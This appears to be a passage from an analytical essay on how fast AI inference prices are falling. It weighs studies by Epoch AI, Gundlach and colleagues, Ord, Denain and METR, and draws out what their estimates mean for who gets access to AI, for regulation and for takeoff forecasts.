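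Roodman and Bye offer a similar guess about why prices fall fastest at new levels of performance. The first company to reach a level can charge a premium until rivals catch up and force the price down. Nils Lehr, a reader, raised the opposite problem in a comment on their article. He noted that AI companies have been running at a loss with investors' money, so subsidies may explain part of the fall, and adding the losses back would make it less steep. Wickham (2026) thinks token prices are mostly not subsidized. In *How much do tokens really cost?*, he looked at what different providers charge for Kimi K3, an open-weight model that he considers close to the best closed ones. This check is sensible but relies on the same assumption that competing providers don't sell below cost.

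Over short periods, a model's price can move separately from the cost of running it. In July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%. Engineers can make an existing model cheaper to run, but its cost is unlikely to drop fivefold on the same day as its price. Roodman and Bye's example of a 725-fold fall also ends with Luna. If their $0.0004 figure uses the reduced price, the fall would have been about 145-fold without the cut.

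Token prices also fell on some indexes during 2026, while the cost of renting GPUs, the chips that run the models, rose. Zhu's index, which adjusts for capability and ends in July, stayed flat. Providers may have been getting more tokens from each hour of GPU time or accepting thinner margins, and list prices would look the same either way.

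## What does it imply for access to AI and for forecasts?

In its review of 2025, Epoch AI wrote that anything AI could already do would soon be very cheap if the price trends held. It had warned in its original study that the fastest trends might not last. The timing depends on how fast prices fall, as the table shows for a task that costs $1,000 today.

| Yearly fall | After one year | After two years | Time until it costs $1 |
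|---|---|---|---|
| 5× | $200 | $40 | 4.3 years |
| 10× | $100 | $10 | 3 years |
| 13× | $77 | $6 | 2.7 years |
| 50× | $20 | $0.40 | 1.8 years |
| 900× | $1.11 | a tenth of a cent | 1 year |

The first three rates come from the later studies of benchmark costs, and they give two-year prices that differ by a factor of about seven. Epoch's original range of 9× to 900× gives two-year prices that differ by a factor of 10,000. Prices have already departed from the 900× trend, so the last row only illustrates how wrong an extrapolation from seven months of data can be.

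Assuming a constant rate of decline is risky. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a new level of performance falls 75× per year at first, but only 4.7× per year two years later. At a steady 75× per year, a $1,000 task would cost 18 cents after two years. If the logarithm of the rate instead fell linearly over those two years, taking the rate from 75× to 4.7×, the task would cost about $3.

### Who gets access?

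People use AI for a task when the result is worth more to them than it costs. If sorting a customer's email is worth two cents to a shop, the shop won't pay ten cents for it but will pay a tenth of a cent. A large price fall therefore brings in new users and uses, as well as saving existing customers money.

The same is true of harmful uses. A fraudster who earns an average of one cent per personalized message loses money if each message costs ten cents to write, but profits if it costs a tenth of a cent. Cheap AI matters most for harms like this that depend on volume. Someone planning a single, very destructive attack might have paid the old price anyway.

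A company that sells access through an API can refuse requests and close accounts, however little it charges, but it can't do that to someone running an open-weight model on their own computer. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a single top gaming GPU, such as NVIDIA's RTX 5090 at under $2,500, could run models as good as the world's best of 6 to 12 months earlier. It cautioned that the lag in real use may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular benchmarks. Phi 4, for example, has strong science scores but recalls facts poorly.

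Epoch AI concluded that any capability of the best models of the day will probably be widely available and unrestricted in less than a year, which complicates regulation. On that estimate, rules that apply only to the leading companies can delay the spread of a dangerous capability by about a year. That delay could still be useful if others use it to prepare defenses. The finding also means that a company can't profit for long from one level of capability and has to keep building better models or better products around them.

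The gap is smaller when the size of the open-weight model isn't limited. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that, since January, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by about four months on Epoch's index of general capability. The largest open-weight models don't fit on a gaming card, so this figure applies to companies that rent servers rather than to people running models at home.

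### Why the best models cost more

Lower prices for old capabilities don't help a customer who needs the best model available. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the record-holding model on a benchmark rose by 3× to 18× per year, while the cost of reaching a fixed score fell by 5× to 10×. In one extreme case they cite, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles.

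Both trends can hold at once because a new record may need much more computation than the old one. In their example, inference gets 10 times cheaper, but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much inference, so the record score costs 10 times as much as before. The table starts with a record that costs $1 per task and repeats that step for a second year.

| | Today's record | Next year's record | The record after that |
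|---|---|---|---|
| Today | $1 | – | – |
| In one year | $0.10 | $10 | – |
| In two years | $0.01 | $1 | $100 |

The price in each column falls 10× per year, while the price of the newest record rises 10× per year. A customer with $1 to spend per task can buy the best model today, but can't afford next year's record-setting model until the year after. If the pattern continued, the models this customer could afford would improve half as fast as the frontier, and the customer would fall further behind every year.

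The researchers found something close to this on GPQA Diamond. Among the models that offered the best value when they came out, scores rose about half as fast when the researchers held the cost of running the benchmark constant. They therefore tie roughly half of the progress to higher spending. On competition mathematics and software tasks, holding the cost constant slowed progress by only 15% to 20%. In mathematics, ten cents bought about the same score as a dollar had three months earlier.

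The evidence on the record-holders themselves is thinner, with only seven on GPQA Diamond and five on each of the other two benchmarks. A model that beats the record by one point at ten times the cost also counts as the new frontier, even if almost nobody needs the extra point. The rise of 3× to 18× therefore probably overstates what most customers would lose by settling for the second-best model. But Gundlach and colleagues reasonably worry about those who do need the best. Many consumers can use the top models today, but if the cost keeps rising, access may narrow to people and organizations with large budgets.

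### Ord and Denain on the cost of reasoning

In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), Toby Ord of the University of Oxford argued that recent progress brought a recurring cost. Developers train reasoning models with reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards a model for answering problems correctly. Ord thinks most of the improvement came from letting the models write much longer chains of reasoning, about 30 times longer in one of his examples. A developer pays for training once and can spread that cost over all its customers, but the longer reasoning adds to the cost of every answer.

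Ord compared the effects of more inference and more RL training using charts that OpenAI published with o1. Using 100 times as much inference raised the model's score on a mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much RL training raised it from about 33% to 66%, roughly half the gain. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through training alone would take 100 × 100, or 10,000, times as much RL.

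RL was good value at first because developers had done so little of it. In Ord's illustration, if RL adds 1% to the cost of a model's main training, ten times as much RL adds only 10%. But once RL costs as much as the rest of training, ten times as much makes the total cost 5.5 times higher. Ord thought the leading companies were close to that point. In the paper version, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he concluded that most further gains from this approach would need orders of magnitude more reasoning tokens, which would make each use much more expensive.

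Replying in Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Jean-Stanislas Denain agreed that new capabilities can be expensive to use at first but doubted that they stay expensive. Developers can train smaller models on the output of large ones, run each model more efficiently, and teach models to reason more concisely. On FrontierMath, scoring about 27% took 43 million output tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or about 5× per year.

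Denain put the overall price decline at very roughly 5× to 10× per year. If rebuilding the web interface of a complex economic model costs $50,000 with the first AI that can do it, the same job would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two at 10× per year. At 5×, it would cost $2,000 after two years. He didn't rely on Epoch's 2025 price study for this estimate because it left out reasoning models and was probably unusually vulnerable to distortion by models tuned for benchmarks.

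Denain also thought Ord's 10,000× figure rested on too little data, because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its charts and Ord estimated the slopes from a few points. Better training methods can also make the RL curve much steeper. Denain accepted that his own trend could slow, since models may need some minimum size to work well as agents, and small models trained on the output of large ones tend to be brittle.

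Denain has the stronger argument about any particular capability, because its price falls quickly. But a company that always wants the newest capability keeps paying the high initial price, as Ord feared. Ord's broader suggestion, that developers may have lost the ability to turn more computation into more intelligence, looks less convincing a year later. Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October 2026 that Epoch's capability index was still rising as fast as before, though one can't tell from an index of scores how much of the rise came from longer reasoning.

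### The cost of AI against the cost of people

A rising bill per task isn't necessarily a problem if the tasks are getting bigger. A builder charges more for a house than for a shed because a house takes more work, not because the builder has become less efficient. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* makes this point about AI and argues that most recent progress probably hasn't come from unsustainable spending on inference.

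To allow for task size, one can compare the AI's cost with what a person would charge for the same work. METR, a research organization, tests AI agents on tasks that it has timed people doing. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that the model completes in half of its attempts. A 2026 analysis of METR's public data estimated the inference cost of successful attempts at tasks near each model's horizon. For recent frontier models, this cost was roughly 3% of the human cost, and the share hadn't risen as the models improved.

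The analysis also tested what would happen if companies refused to spend more than 1/32, or about 3%, of the human cost. Time horizons still doubled about every three months. On these tasks, then, ability limited automation much more than price did.

Ord had reached a more worrying conclusion from METR's results in another essay, *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* summarizes it as a suggestion that the dollar cost of agents' tasks may be growing even faster than their length. His method takes the budget per task beyond which a model stops improving much and divides it by the model's time horizon. But that budget has to cover successes on tasks much longer than the horizon. For GPT-5, the budget was more than $10 for a horizon of one to two hours, while the model's successful attempts at tasks of that length had a median cost of $1.29.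 The method therefore overstates the cost of an hour of work by amounts that vary widely between models, so it's a poor guide to the trend.

But the 3% figure is probably too low for real work. It counts only successful attempts, and a model fails about half of its tasks at this length. If failures cost as much as successes, each success costs about 6% of the human price. Someone also has to check which attempts succeeded. Mira, a reader of Roodman and Bye's article, argued that the price of finished work includes retries, checking and a person who signs it off, and that this price probably falls much more slowly than 13× per year. If checking costs 10% of the human price, even free inference would only cut the total from 16% to 10%.

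### Which rate belongs in a forecast?

Some forecasts of AI progress need a rate of decline because AI systems can do research that improves AI. Takeoff models, which estimate how fast AI would advance once it did most of that research, have to assume how many AI workers a developer can run:

number of AI workers = budget / cost per worker

A budget of $1 million a day can pay for 10,000 AI workers at $100 a day each. If the cost falls 3× per year, the same budget can pay for 90,000 after two years. At 10× per year it can pay for 1 million, and at 50× it can pay for 25 million.

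Epoch's 50× median doesn't belong in this formula because it measures the decline in market prices, which a developer doesn't pay to run its own models. Market prices also fall when sellers' margins shrink or chips get cheaper. A developer with a fixed stock of chips gains only the roughly 3× per year that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to better algorithms. A developer that spends a fixed dollar budget on new chips also gains from cheaper hardware, for a total of about 4.6× per year. But many forecasts already estimate separately how many chips a company will own, so using the price decline as well would count the hardware twice.

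The 3× figure is uncertain, and it averages across performance levels. A takeoff model is mostly about abilities that AI has only just reached, where costs fall fastest. A forecaster could therefore defend a higher number for the first year or so after AI reaches an ability, but would need evidence that the faster decline came from better algorithms and not from shrinking profit margins.

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, is based on computing power, not market prices. It assumes that the leading AI company makes large gains in algorithmic efficiency by the end of 2027 and uses 6% of its computing power to run AI researchers. It estimates that this could run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI, each thinking 50 times as fast as a human, which would match the amount of thinking done by 50 million people at normal speed.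 An estimate like this is very sensitive to the assumed efficiency gain. Using 50× instead of 3× for a single year would make the workforce about 17 times larger.

A later model from the AI Futures Project includes cost in its definition of a milestone called the Automated Coder. If AI could do the coding in 2031 but was too expensive to use until 2035, the milestone would fall in 2035. The length of the wait depends on how fast prices fall. A system that is 100 times too expensive becomes affordable in about four years if prices fall 3× per year, two years at 10×, and fourteen months at 50×.

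### How many agents could there be?

Epoch AI has also estimated how many AI agents the world's chips could run. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) start with the projected 2025–2027 supply of high-bandwidth memory, the part that limits chip production. From this they work out how many advanced GPUs companies could make, then multiply by the number of agents each GPU can run at once.

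According to Stewart's summary, these chips could run about 30 to 170 million agents based on frontier models. An agent can work all 168 hours of the week, so together they could work as many hours as roughly 140 to 720 million full-time employees. The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, the same chips could run 1.9 billion agents, at least eleven times as many. These are estimates of capacity, which could arrive later if data centers are delayed.

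The capacity to run AI is growing quickly even without better models. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the world's capacity to run agents grew much faster than its raw computing power, which grew 2.6×. If algorithms also cut the computation per task to a third each year, the number of agents of a given ability could grow about 14-fold annually. That estimate would be too high if Li's measure already includes some of those algorithmic improvements.

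It is much less clear that customers will want so many agents. Li and Bye calculate that using only a fifth of this computing power to serve paying customers at current API prices would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. If the leading developers' annual revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, as it has recently, it would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027.

Duane McMullen, a reader, objected that assuming current prices is a big assumption when prices halve every quarter. If prices fell 13× and the number of paid agents stayed the same, the $2.6 to $5.3 trillion would shrink to between $0.2 and $0.4 trillion. But the 13× rate is for a fixed level of performance, and by 2027 companies will mostly be selling better models than today's. Sellers seldom cut the price of a model already on sale by much. Zhu found that the price of the same model fell by only about 10% a year over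 2025 and 2026, far more slowly than the price of a given capability. Assuming constant prices is therefore more reasonable for a revenue forecast than it first looks.
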